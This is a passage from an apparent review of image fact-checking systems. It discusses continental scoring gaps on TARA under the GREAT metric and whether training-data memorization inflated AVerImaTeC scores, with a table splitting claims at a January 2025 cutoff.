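NewsRECON has the opposite gap on TARA, with its lowest location score for North America and differences of more than 30 points between continents in some periods. Tonglet and colleagues attribute this to the labels, which often name a neighbourhood of New York for American pictures but only a city or country elsewhere. That can hardly be the whole explanation, because the answer "New York City" would be a few kilometres off for any of its neighbourhoods and would score about 0.99 on GREAT. The answer "United States" would score zero, since the country's central point is some 2,000 km away, whereas the name of a small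 European country would still get most of the credit. The gap may therefore come partly from the score. Counting how often the system names the right country on each continent would separate the two explanations.

### Answers from training

A model may also answer correctly because the picture or the fact-check was in its training data. That is no problem for a fact-checker with an old photograph, but it makes test scores a poor guide to how well the model will do on new ones. HUMANE and AIC CTU generate questions and answers in a single step, so it is hard to tell whether an answer comes from the evidence or from the model's training.

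Cao and colleagues checked whether memorized training data had helped HUMANE by splitting the AVerImaTeC test claims at January 2025, the training cutoff of its main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. If it had helped, scores should be lower on later claims.

| Team | 330 earlier claims | 22 later claims |
|---|---|---|
| HUMANE | 0.533 | 0.727 |
| ADA-AGGR | 0.530 | 0.636 |
| AIC CTU | 0.333 | 0.545 |
| XxP | 0.255 | 0.273 |
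| REVEAL | 0.242 | 0.136 |
| fv | 0.149 | 0.273 |
| Baseline | 0.109 | 0.182 |

Six of the seven systems did better on the later claims. Cao and colleagues think this is because evidence about recent events is easier to find. The result is reassuring but weak evidence, because with only 22 claims a single verdict moves the score by 4.5 points. HUMANE got 16 right, which is compatible with a true rate from about 52% to 87%, and its score on the earlier claims lies within that range. The agreement among the systems is also weak evidence, because they all judged the same 22 claims, which may have been easier. Easier-to-find evidence could also hide a real loss of accuracy from having no memory of the claims. The January date may not fit the models that the other teams used.

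A more direct check is to ask the same questions without any pages. If a model still gives the exact date of an obscure photograph, the date probably comes from training. Geng and colleagues compared claims from 2023 and 2024 and found no sign of leaks, but their comparison did not cover the context questions. NewsRECON offers some indirect evidence, because it takes its answers from articles. On the 5Pils-OOC pictures from 2022 and 2023, which are newer than its training data, it scored 41.4% on GREAT, against 38.7% on the whole set.

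Answering the AVerImaTeC question mainly requires more new claims. With 22, the standard error of a score is about ten points; about 280 would reduce it to three. VeriTaS, with 1,000 claims from early 2026, is already large enough, at least until the next models train on them.
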